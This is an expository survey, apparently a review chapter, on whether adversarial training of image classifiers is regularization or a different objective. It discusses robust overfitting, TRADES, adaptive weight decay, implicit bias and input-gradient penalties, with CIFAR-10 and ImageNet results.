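Wen and colleagues accept that adversarial training is regularization and ask why it lowers clean accuracy. They begin with a theorem that bounds the gap between training and test loss for a robust network. The loss in the theorem is 0 when the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score) is above a threshold γ. It rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero. The bound has roughly the form

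max(0, 1 − u/γ) + √(2 · log 2 · K/n)

where n is the number of training examples and K is the number of small balls needed to cover the data. The quantity u is a lower bound on the margins near the training examples. It multiplies the smallest distance from these examples to the decision boundary by the smallest singular value of each layer's weight matrix and by a similar factor for the last layer. Robustness should help in two ways, since it keeps the boundary away from the training examples and allows larger balls, so that fewer cover the data.

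The bound is far too loose to predict the gap. If covering the data took 10¹⁰ balls, a modest number for images, the second term would be about 526 with 50,000 examples, but the gap can never exceed 1. Wen and colleagues use the theorem only to decide what to measure, namely margins and singular values.

Wen and colleagues trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at max-norm radii of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. As the radius grew, the margins clustered closer to zero. In most layers, the singular values of the weight matrix were also less spread out at radius 16 than at radius 4, so the layer stretched changes in different directions more evenly. They conclude that adversarial training makes the network smoother in all directions, including those that separate one class from another. Attacks then change the scores less, but the network is also less confident, and more test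 images end up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary.

The loss gap can therefore shrink while accuracy falls. Suppose there are two classes and two test images. A confident network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on one image and 0.01 on the other, so its average cross-entropy is 2.31 and its error rate is 50%. A less confident network gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 on both. Its average cross-entropy is only 0.80, but it misclassifies both images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), test loss tended to fall as the radius grew, even as the test error rate rose. Training loss rose, which narrowed the gap further.

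Wen and colleagues attribute the higher training loss and smaller loss gap to regularization, and they take the lower accuracy to mean that this regularization rules out good classifiers along with bad ones. The smaller loss gap is weak evidence for this, however, because it can come from lower confidence alone, without any change in which functions the network can learn. For example, dividing every class score by ten would change no prediction, but it would raise the loss on training images that the network fits confidently and lower the loss on confident mistakes.

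Two of their observations also fit poorly with the theory. The bound is smaller for larger margins, but the networks with smaller margins had smaller loss gaps. They attribute this to the looseness of the bound. On CIFAR-10, the gap in error rate widened as the radius grew, which agrees with the accuracies in the table above. They attribute this partly to a kind of overfitting that adversarial training cannot control.

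### Robust overfitting

When large networks are trained on clean data, test error usually keeps falling or levels off after the network has fitted the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, show that robust test error instead rises if adversarial training continues too long, which they call robust overfitting. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) at a radius of 8/255, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to a minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling.

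Clean test error on the same network fell slightly between the same two points, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone tracking only clean error would have seen no reason to stop training.

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. With max-norm perturbations, robust test error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. When they continued training a published ImageNet network at a radius of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Other learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves but not better results.

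Larger networks overfit too, but they still end up with lower robust error, so using a smaller network doesn't solve the problem. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

Early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out data, worked best. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this purpose and compared the result with standard ways of reducing overfitting, using an 18-layer residual network. In the table, the best checkpoint is the one with the lowest robust test error during training, so the figure slightly underestimates its true error.

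| Method added to adversarial training | Robust test error, end of training | Robust test error, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on squared weights (weight decay) | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout (hiding a square patch of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (averaging pairs of images and their labels) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
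| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 47.1% | 40.2% |

For early stopping, the first column gives the error of the checkpoint chosen on held-out images. No other method did better at the end of training. Only training with extra images produced a best checkpoint much better than early stopping alone, and its robust error varied so much between epochs that choosing a good checkpoint was essential.

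The weight-decay result is reported inconsistently. The best penalty strength is 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in a figure caption. An appendix lists the final error as 51.4%, but also as 8.8 points above the best checkpoint's 46.4%, which would make it 55.2%. The text also calls weight decay the best explicit regularizer, although the penalty on absolute weights ended at 53.0%, which is lower than 55.2%. These inconsistencies don't affect the comparison with early stopping, since all the final errors are above its 46.9%. But without the original data, we can't say which penalty strength produced the result.

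Weak penalties did not stop the overfitting. Strong ones removed the gap between training and test error, but the network then fitted even the training set badly, and its robust test error was worse.

### Changing the strength of weight decay during training

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found the same dilemma with a fixed penalty and tried to escape it by changing the strength during training. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero with a force proportional to its strength times their norm. Their method sets the strength at each step to

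(chosen ratio) × (norm of the loss gradient) / (norm of the weights)

so that this pull stays a constant fraction of the loss gradient, 2.2% on CIFAR-10. With fixed weight decay, this fraction changes as the gradient and the weights change. The adaptive version adds almost no computation.

They compared it with the best fixed strength from a grid search, using early stopping for both methods. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, a wide residual network had these results:

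- With fixed weight decay, clean accuracy was 84.31% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.19%.
- With adaptive weight decay, clean accuracy was 87.08% and robust accuracy was 50.03%.

Robust accuracy also rose on CIFAR-100, from 22.53% to 27.15%, and on all four of the other datasets. Clean accuracy rose on five of the six datasets. Rice and colleagues had found little gain from combining weight decay with early stopping, so how one applies the penalty seems to matter.

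It is less clear that the adaptive penalty works by limiting capacity. The norm of the CIFAR-10 network's weights fell from 35.58 to 7.11, but wide residual networks use batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of most layers. Shrinking the weights of such a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, though it makes a given training step larger relative to the weights. Ghiasi and colleagues also evaluated the fixed-penalty objective on both trained CIFAR-10 networks. Its value was 0.08 for the network trained with the adaptive penalty and 0.58 for the network trained to minimize that objective. So part of the gain on CIFAR-10 must come from better optimization rather than a better objective. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the fixed-penalty run had the lower value.

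### Whether a regularizer can need regularizing

Robust overfitting is a possible argument against the capacity view. Regularization is supposed to prevent overfitting, but adversarial training overfits and needs early stopping, so it isn't simply a regularizer.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model trained with one regularizer can still need another. Ridge regression is regularization even when its penalty is too small to prevent overfitting. Practitioners routinely combine weight decay with dropout and data augmentation, and the early MNIST result came from a network that used dropout as well as adversarial training.

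If adversarial training behaves like a regularizer that is too weak, a larger perturbation radius should narrow the gap between training and test performance, as a stronger weight penalty did for Rice and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wen and colleagues, a larger radius narrowed the gap in clean loss but widened the gap in clean error rate. The radius therefore doesn't act like the strength of a weight penalty when we measure errors, which are what most users care about.

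The damage is also unusual in that the CIFAR-10 network's clean test error fell by half a point while its robust test error rose by 8.2 points. If the network had simply been memorizing accidents of the training set, we might expect both errors to rise. It looks more like the network had enough data to learn the clean task but not the robust one, which fits the large improvement from extra images. ImageNet fits this explanation less well, since clean error there rose from 37.0% to 50.5%, although the results varied widely between epochs.

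Changing the penalty with adaptive weight decay raised robust accuracy by almost five points on the same images, which is evidence that the problem is not only a shortage of data.

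## The view that it is a different objective

Robust overfitting suggests that classifying clean images and classifying attacked images are separate tasks that need different amounts of data. On this view, adversarial training estimates the average loss under attack rather than on clean images, so we should expect it to find a different classifier than standard training does.

### Choosing the attack before the loss

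Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this reading its standard form. They first fix an attack model, the set S of perturbations that a classifier must withstand, and only then write down what training should minimize:

ρ(θ) = average over the population of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

ρ is the risk under attack, an average over every input the classifier might meet, not only the training set. Without the perturbations, it would be the clean risk. Adversarial training estimates ρ from a sample, just as clean training estimates the clean risk. If ρ is close to zero, no perturbation in S raises the loss much on a typical input, whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

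Mądry and colleagues argue that the new objective needs a larger network, because a boundary that separates balls around the data is more complicated than one that separates the points. They trained MNIST networks of increasing size against PGD. The smallest networks predicted the same class for every input, although they became accurate classifiers under clean training. As the networks grew, the adversarial loss fell. This fits the view that adversarial training changes the objective, but it isn't decisive, since a penalty that is too strong can also push a small network toward a constant prediction.

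### Unlimited data

A better test is whether the method would still change the solution if training data were unlimited. A penalty that serves only to reduce estimation error can shrink as the data grow, so the solution converges to the clean optimum. In linear regression on inputs with variance 1, for example, a ridge penalty of strength 1/n shrinks the coefficients to about 99% of their true values with 100 examples and 99.99% with 10,000, apart from sampling error. In the earlier regression example, adversarial training at radius 0.5 shrinks them to 52% even with unlimited data, because the radius is part of the threat model and does not shrink as the data grow.

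Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an extreme classification example. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate between strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no clean error, but every input lies within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has 50% clean error and 50% robust error.

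No classifier does better than 50% under attack, by the same pairing argument as in the earlier threshold example. Each input in the first strip pairs with the point 0.1 to its right, which has the opposite label, and the other strips pair up in the same way. With unlimited data, clean training would find the striped classifier, while adversarial training on the error rate would favor the constant one. The best classifier also changes in the threshold example, though less, with the best threshold moving from 0 to −0.2.

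The result of this test depends on how one sets a method's strength, not on its algebraic form. A ridge penalty also leaves a permanent gap if its strength never shrinks, and adversarial training leaves no permanent gap if the adversary's radius shrinks like 1/√n, as it does in the kernel and Wasserstein results.

In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang (2025) find the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve when it estimates a smooth function f from n noisy examples and an adversary perturbs the inputs at test time. Up to constants, this error is the usual estimation error plus an attack term. The estimation error falls as n grows, while the attack term depends on the size of the perturbations and the smoothness of f.

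There is therefore a critical attack size, below which the attack hardly matters, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of examples n grows. For a function of one variable with a bounded slope, the estimation error falls like n^(−1/3), and an attack of size r adds an error of order r. Ignoring constants, the critical size is about 0.1 with 1,000 examples and 0.01 with a million, so an attack of size 0.05 would be a minor source of error with 1,000 examples but the main source with a million.

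Their estimator fits polynomials in small neighborhoods of the input. The width of the neighborhoods is an ordinary regularization parameter that controls how much the estimator smooths. Under a weak attack, the usual width, which shrinks as data accumulate, achieves the best rate. Under a strong attack, the width must be adapted to the size of the attack.

### Convergence as the noise vanishes

The convergence condition mentioned earlier is a formal version of this test from the theory of inverse problems. In that theory, a regularization method is a family of stable reconstructions and a rule that chooses one of them according to the noise level δ. The method is convergent if its largest error over all noise of size up to δ goes to zero as δ does.

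Burger and colleagues prove that adversarial training is convergent for a simple type of reconstruction. The operator A, which turns signals into measurements, scales each of a set of perpendicular directions by its own factor σ, and the reconstruction multiplies each measured component by a gain g. The exact inverse uses g = 1/σ. Adversarial training chooses the gains that minimize the largest squared error that noise of length up to δ can cause, averaged over signals.

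The proof compares the trained gains with those of the exact inverse, capped at 1/√δ. With the cap, noise of length δ changes the reconstruction by at most √δ. The cap affects only directions with σ below √δ, and the share of the signal in those directions vanishes as δ goes to zero, because the signal has finite average energy. The capped inverse's worst-case error therefore goes to zero. The trained gains have the lowest worst-case error, so their error goes to zero too.

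Burger and colleagues also solve a variant in which the adversary can change each measured component by up to δ. If the signal's component in some direction is a standard normal variable, their formula implies that adversarial training inverts this direction exactly when σ is at least 1.25δ and discards it when σ is at most 0.80δ. It therefore discards a direction with σ = 0.05 when δ = 0.1 but recovers it exactly when δ = 0.01.

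The theorem covers the second change, not a fixed budget. If δ stays at 0.1, the direction with σ = 0.05 remains lost even if the real noise disappears. More training signals wouldn't help either, because the analysis already averages over the whole distribution of signals. An image classifier trained at radius 8/255 corresponds to one fixed member of the family. Applying the theorem's logic to it would mean letting the radius go to zero, which would remove the protection the radius was meant to provide.

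### Whether the true label may change inside the ball

The strip example depends on a debatable definition. When the adversary moves an input from one strip to the next, the correct label changes, but the usual definition of robust error still counts predicting the new label as a mistake. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) propose counting a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human, gives the same label before and after it. The trained classifier must also agree with the reference at the original input, since otherwise the mistake is an ordinary error.

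Under this definition, the striped classifier has zero adversarial risk, because every perturbation that changes its prediction also changes the true label. Suggala and colleagues prove a more general result. If the reference has the lowest possible clean error and training can choose any function, then for every λ, every minimizer of the clean error plus λ times the adversarial risk also has the lowest possible clean error. They prove the same for logistic loss if the probability of each label stays a fixed distance away from one half.

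With unlimited data, the changed objective in this sense of adversarial training has the same solution as the original one, even at a fixed radius. That makes it much easier to call the adversarial term regularization. If only one classifier has the lowest clean error, the term isn't needed with unlimited data, since clean training would find that classifier anyway.

The usual definition gives the same result under a margin condition, which requires that some classifier with the lowest clean error never changes its prediction within ε of an input. If no such classifier exists, a large enough weight on the adversarial term leads to a classifier with a higher clean error. Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with linear classifiers trained on 100,000 examples from two squares that are 2 apart, where 30% of the labels disagree with the majority in their square. The clean error stayed at 30%,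 the lowest possible, for ε up to 1 and could rise above that for larger ε.

Whether the usual objective has a different optimum on photographs is therefore an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Sharif and colleagues, which suggest that CIFAR-10 violates the margin condition at a max-norm radius of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. Suggala and colleagues consider the question open at typical radii. If the condition holds at those radii, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 must be due to limited data, limited networks or imperfect optimization, and could in principle be recovered. The claim that the objective itself lowers clean accuracy would then be wrong for CIFAR-10, although it is right for the strips.

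Adversarial training can matter even when it doesn't raise the lowest clean error, because several classifiers may achieve that error. Suggala and colleagues consider inputs that vary in only k of d coordinates. The data don't determine a linear classifier's weights on the other coordinates, so clean gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. A max-norm attack can exploit all of these weights at once. In the theorem, a radius of 2‖w*‖²/√(d − k) is enough to fool the classifier on at least 95% of inputs, where w* is the weight vector of the reference classifier. If ‖w*‖ = 2, this radius is 0.08 with 10,000 unused coordinates and 0.008 with a million.

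More data of the same kind can't break this tie, but the adversarial term can, much as the smallest-norm rule does in regression with more parameters than examples. This is probably the clearest case for calling adversarial training regularization under either definition.

Suggala and colleagues also bound the two adversarial terms for logistic loss. Under the usual definition, the term is at most ε times the steepest slope of the classifier's score inside each ball, averaged over the balls. Under theirs, it is at most the smaller of that quantity and twice the largest difference between the classifier and the reference. Their definition therefore also favors agreement with the reference, and the reference can be steep where the true label changes. These upper bounds describe tendencies but don't determine the solution.

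For linear classifiers under the usual definition, the term is at least ½ε‖w‖* times the clean error rate and at most ε‖w‖*. At a clean error rate of 5%, the upper bound is 40 times the lower bound.

### An objective with a visible penalty

Zhang and colleagues designed a training method, TRADES, that looks like a penalized loss and a changed objective at once. They start from the same split of robust error into clean error and boundary error as the perimeter result. They then replace each part with a smooth loss that training can reduce. For several classes, the objective is the average over the data of

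ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in the ball of ℓ(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The first term compares the prediction with the label, and the second compares the predictions at the clean and perturbed inputs.

The second term doesn't use the label, so it is a regularization term even under the strict definition of Kukačka and colleagues, and one can estimate it from unlabeled images. The attack can't start at x because the term is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. The algorithm adds a little random noise to x before it runs PGD.

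Zhang and colleagues could vary the strength at a fixed radius because it is an explicit parameter. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 0.031 and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight on the second term (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

TRADES had 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on a larger network with a weight of 6, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues label TRADES "regularization" and the other method "robust opt." in their results table.

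The mathematical difference is smaller than the labels suggest. Zhang and colleagues derive the penalty from an upper bound on robust error, so it stands in for part of that error. The penalty also does not shrink as the sample grows. In their strip example, where the whole population is available, they note that the solution tends to the striped classifier as λ goes to infinity and to the constant one as λ goes to zero. If the two terms were the clean and boundary errors themselves, with a weight w on the boundary error, the objective would equal w for the striped classifier and ½ for the constant one, so the constant classifier would have the lower value of the two whenever w exceeds ½.

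For regression with squared error and a weight of 1, Peng and Yang show that the TRADES objective is between half and five times the risk under attack, measured against the true function at the original input. This holds after they subtract from the objective the variance of the noise in the targets, which no method can reduce. If one quantity is small, so is the other. But objectives that agree only up to a constant factor can have different minimizers, so this result doesn't make TRADES and adversarial training interchangeable.

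### A training distribution that moves

Adversarial training also resembles data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of the examples, such as flipped or cropped images. Kukačka and colleagues classify it as data augmentation.

The distribution of flipped images stays the same throughout training, but the perturbed images depend on the current parameters. Each update changes which perturbations are worst, so adversarial training never minimizes its loss on a fixed dataset. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify taking the gradient at the perturbed inputs, but acknowledge that its assumptions fail for their networks, because ReLU units are not differentiable at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

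In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, perturbations did the most damage when they were computed on the network under attack. Seven steps of PGD against the adversarially trained network itself lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Perturbations computed on an independently trained copy lowered it only to 64.2%, and those computed on a clean-trained copy only to 86.0%. A fixed set of adversarial images made in advance with another network would therefore miss many of the most damaging perturbations. They also point out that networks trained on perturbations from other networks remain vulnerable to PGD.

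Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, tested whether a changing dataset is enough to produce the effects of adversarial training. They tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, in four types of network on CIFAR-10. In clean training with step size η, sharpness usually rose and then hovered around 2/η. In adversarial training it also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend. When they randomly perturbed a convolutional network's training data at each step, sharpness behaved as in clean training, so the downward trend requires perturbations that respond to the network.

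*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* reports sharper curvature in adversarially trained networks, which conflicts with the finding that sharpness is lower during adversarial training. The difference may come from the training method, because Feng and Paudice used gradient descent on the whole dataset with squared error, which is not how practitioners usually train classifiers.

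### Which solution gradient descent selects

Implicit regularization can still occur when the objective changes. For linear classifiers, the question is whether an adversary changes gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions or only the conditions a solution must satisfy.

In clean logistic regression on separable classes, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the direction of the solution to

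minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ wᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every example

A max-norm attack of radius ε lowers each margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Feng and Paudice prove that if the classes remain separable under attack, adversarial gradient descent converges to the direction of the solution to

minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ wᵀxᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every example

Gradient descent is still biased toward a small Euclidean norm, and the adversary changes only the constraint. An earlier proof of this result, by Li and colleagues, required step sizes of order e^(−√d) in d dimensions, up to constants in the exponent. Ignoring those constants, that is about 10⁻²⁴ for a small color image with 3,072 values. Feng and Paudice allow any constant step size, so the result no longer requires impractically small steps.

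One of their datasets illustrates the difference with two examples of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). The attack radius is 0.25 and the classifier has no intercept. Clean training converges to the direction (2, 1)/√5, while adversarial training converges to (1, 0). The adversary can reduce the second coordinate of the first example to zero, so a positive weight on that coordinate lengthens the weight vector without increasing the worst-case margin.

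With a Euclidean attack, the constraint would subtract ε‖w‖₂ instead. This lowers the margin of every unit vector w by the same amount, so the direction with the largest margin doesn't change. Clean and adversarial training therefore converge to the same direction, provided that the classes stay separable under the attack. The adversary changes that direction only when the attack's dual norm differs from the norm that gradient descent already implicitly minimizes.

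The limit describes very long training. The distance to the final direction shrinks like log log t / log t, where t is the number of steps, and Feng and Paudice prove that this rate is exact for the two-example dataset. After a million steps, this ratio is still about 0.19. A classifier whose training stops earlier can therefore be far from the direction in the theorem.

Large steps can also keep the adversarial loss high. For any radius ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which no constant step size brings the loss below a fixed positive value within T steps. The dataset is a single example with one large coordinate and many tiny ones, each smaller than ε. The adversary gives each tiny coordinate the opposite sign from its weight, so each update pushes the weight toward zero, and large steps make it jump across zero repeatedly. If training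 continues, the loss increases infinitely often.

No comparable dataset exists for clean logistic regression, where, after some point, the loss falls at every step. But the construction needs 16T⁴ tiny coordinates for T steps, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show what happens on typical data.

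## How close explicit penalties come to adversarial training

If adversarial training works mainly by flattening the loss around each training image, training on clean images with a flatness penalty should give about the same robustness. In the experiments so far, such penalties nearly match adversarial training at small perturbation radii and fall behind at larger ones. The size of that gap depends on the network and on how well the adversarial baseline was trained.

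### Early gradient penalties

In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with proposing a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm of the input gradient as a defense. Such penalties had not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training, and several other defenses based on small gradients had turned out to rely on gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman tried to show that a gradient penalty could avoid both problems.

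The first-order expansion gives a penalty on the norm of the gradient, not its square. Finlay and Oberman derive the square from a different adversary, who may move an input any distance v but pays ‖v‖²/(2δ) for the move. If the loss is linear, the best move has length δ‖g‖* and a net gain of δ‖g‖*²/2, so this adversary moves an input farther where the loss is steeper. If the loss has curvature of at most C, and δC is below 1, the gain is at most

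δ‖g‖*² / (2(1 − δC))

The penalized loss is therefore an upper bound on this adversary's objective. Using it doesn't require knowing δ or C, because both are absorbed into the tuned penalty strength λ.

Like Ororbia and colleagues, they replace double backpropagation with a finite difference, which was about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The finite difference also reflects any kink its small step crosses, which an exact gradient would miss.

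They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with PGD and three other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. These are the CIFAR-10 results for max-norm attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
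| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman are generous in calling the penalty competitive with adversarial training, because adversarial training at radius 2/255 had lower error than the stronger penalty on clean images and at both attack radii. The penalty's clear advantage was that it took half the time. It also did better under Euclidean attacks, where the average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81 for the stronger penalty and 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. But the adversarially trained network was trained against max-norm perturbations, and the penalized network had higher clean error, 20.3% against 16.3%.

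Finlay and Oberman also used the gradients and samples of the linearization error to estimate an upper bound on the error under attack. At 8/255 the estimate for the stronger penalty was 55.3%, but the attacks caused an error of 58.7%. They describe the bound as heuristic, and it can't serve as a guarantee because the measured error exceeded it.

On ImageNet, they trained penalized networks but no adversarially trained ones, because multi-step adversarial training would have taken too long. With the stronger penalty, the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label isn't among the network's five highest scores) was 52.8% under attacks of size 2/255 and 95.9% at 8/255, compared with 90.2% and 98.9% after clean training. The penalty therefore worked on ImageNet, but this experiment doesn't show that it matches adversarial training there. The penalty used the Euclidean norm of the gradient,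 which is not the dual of the max norm used in these attacks.

Other early penalties targeted the error of the linear approximation. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and the local-linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues came close to adversarial training in tests that predate AutoAttack. The local-linearity penalty still uses a few PGD steps to search the ball, so it isn't computed from clean inputs alone.

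### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) provides a much closer contest. It uses Swin-B, a vision transformer, which is a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The training loss is

0.8 · ℓ(θ; x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, g is the input gradient, ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation used to normalize pixel values. Dividing by σ converts the radius into normalized units, so (ε/σ)‖g‖₁ is the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss increase.

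The weights make the penalty stronger than in the first-order expansion. The estimate is weighted 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 relative to the cross-entropy, so up to an overall factor the loss is the first-order formula for a radius of 6/255. The larger weight may compensate for some of the curvature that the formula leaves out.

The comparison network trained on adversarial examples from three PGD steps at 4/255. Both networks started from the same type of clean-trained checkpoint and trained for 100 epochs with nearly the same recipe. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under max-norm AutoAttack.

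| Training on ImageNet, Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalized network never trained on perturbed images but reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at radius 4/255. It trailed by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The paper notes that the two smaller gaps may be underestimates, because the adversarially trained network was trained only at 4/255 and might have done better at the smaller radii if it had been trained for them.

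The networks also differed slightly in clean accuracy. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the cross-entropy weight to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%. If we interpolate between the two penalized networks to match the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy of 77.20%, the gap in robust accuracy at 4/255 is about 4.2 points. Over this range, a stronger penalty can't close the gap without reducing clean accuracy.

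The gradient penalty took less computation than adversarial training. A clean training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each of the three PGD steps in adversarial training adds another such pair, for a total of eight passes, while the penalty needs five. Measured times per batch were 0.75 seconds for clean training, 1.85 for the penalty and 2.94 for adversarial training, so the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training.

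The penalized network's robust accuracy doesn't seem to come from a weak attack. Doubling the iterations of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Perturbations computed on the penalized network reduced its accuracy to 54%, while those computed on the adversarially trained network reduced it only to 63.6%. If misleading gradients had weakened the direct attacks, we might expect the transferred perturbations to do more damage.

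The choice of network affects robust accuracy more than the choice between the penalty and adversarial training. Among the publicly released networks that the paper tested at 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 35.0% robust accuracy, Swin-B had 56.2%, and the larger Swin-L had 59.6%. The 21-point difference between ResNet-50 and Swin-B is more than four times the gap between the two methods. A penalty tested on a recent network can easily appear to beat adversarial training if the adversarial baseline uses an older network.

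The choice of training recipe can also make a comparison misleading. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an 18-layer residual network, the gradient penalty gave 77.7% clean and 39.6% AutoAttack accuracy, while the paper's adversarially trained baseline had 69.8% and 42.1%. The penalty therefore lost 2.5 points of robust accuracy and gained almost 8 points of clean accuracy. But *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reports 80.6% clean and 47.0% AutoAttack accuracy for the same architecture trained with ten PGD steps, which is better than the penalized network on both measures. The recipes differ in more than the number of steps, and robust overfitting may have hurt the weaker baseline, which trained for 300 epochs. Whatever the cause, the small gap on CIFAR-10 partly reflects a weak baseline.

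### Why the gap grows with the radius

The first-order expansion leaves out a remainder that, for a smooth loss, scales as ε². If the gap in robust accuracy were proportional to this remainder, quadrupling the radius from 1/255 to 4/255 would make the gap 16 times as large. In the Swin-B experiment, it grew by a factor of about 11. We shouldn't expect the two factors to match, because accuracy isn't proportional to loss and the penalized network started with slightly higher clean accuracy. But the expansion predicts that the gap will grow much faster than the radius, as it did here.

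Measurements inside the ball support this explanation. At the original images, the two robust networks had similar curvature, as noted earlier, and their input gradients had the same average Euclidean length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the network trained only on clean images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* also measured the loss along the path from each of 1,000 images toward a perturbed version found by five PGD steps. The adversarially trained network had the higher loss very close to the image, but farther out the loss, gradient and curvature all grew faster in the penalized network.

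We would expect this from a penalty that depends only on the slope at the training image. It does not discourage the loss from becoming steep a few pixel levels away, where PGD evaluates it. A test of linearity over the whole ball also distinguishes the networks. It compares the loss at a point between two random perturbations with the weighted average of the losses at those perturbations. The average squared error was 0.0000082 for adversarial training and 0.0000186 for the penalty, compared with 0.0036 for clean training.

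The networks also differ on images they misclassify even without an attack. On these images, the adversarially trained network mostly had large input gradients, while the penalized network often had small ones. Flattening the loss around an image the network already gets wrong doesn't raise robust accuracy, so some of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

Applying the gradient penalty at PGD examples instead of the original images closes the gap with adversarial training. After one more epoch of training with this penalty, the adversarially trained network reached 56.5% robust accuracy, slightly more than with adversarial training alone. Applying the penalty at randomly perturbed images raised the penalized network's accuracy by only 0.4 points after ten more epochs. So it matters where the penalty is applied, and random noise is a poor way to find where the loss becomes steep.

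Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, found the same dependence on the radius with a penalty that uses no input gradients at all. Their method relies on an algebraic description of a ReLU layer. Let z be the vector of inputs to the layer's units, and let v be its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere, rescaled to length one. Then the layer's output is

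(I − vvᵀ)z

For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1), and the formula removes the second coordinate to give (3, 0), as ReLU does.

Substituting this formula for every activation in a network with L layers splits the network, at a given input, into two parts. The first is a linear function (plus a constant) that is the same for all inputs. The second depends on the input but responds to changes along at most L − 1 directions, which are determined by the weights and the vectors v from the forward pass. Johnson and Rim penalize the network's response along these directions. The extra computation consists only of forward passes, and training takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps.

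They tested whether attacks use these directions by removing them from adversarial perturbations on MNIST. The attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.4%.

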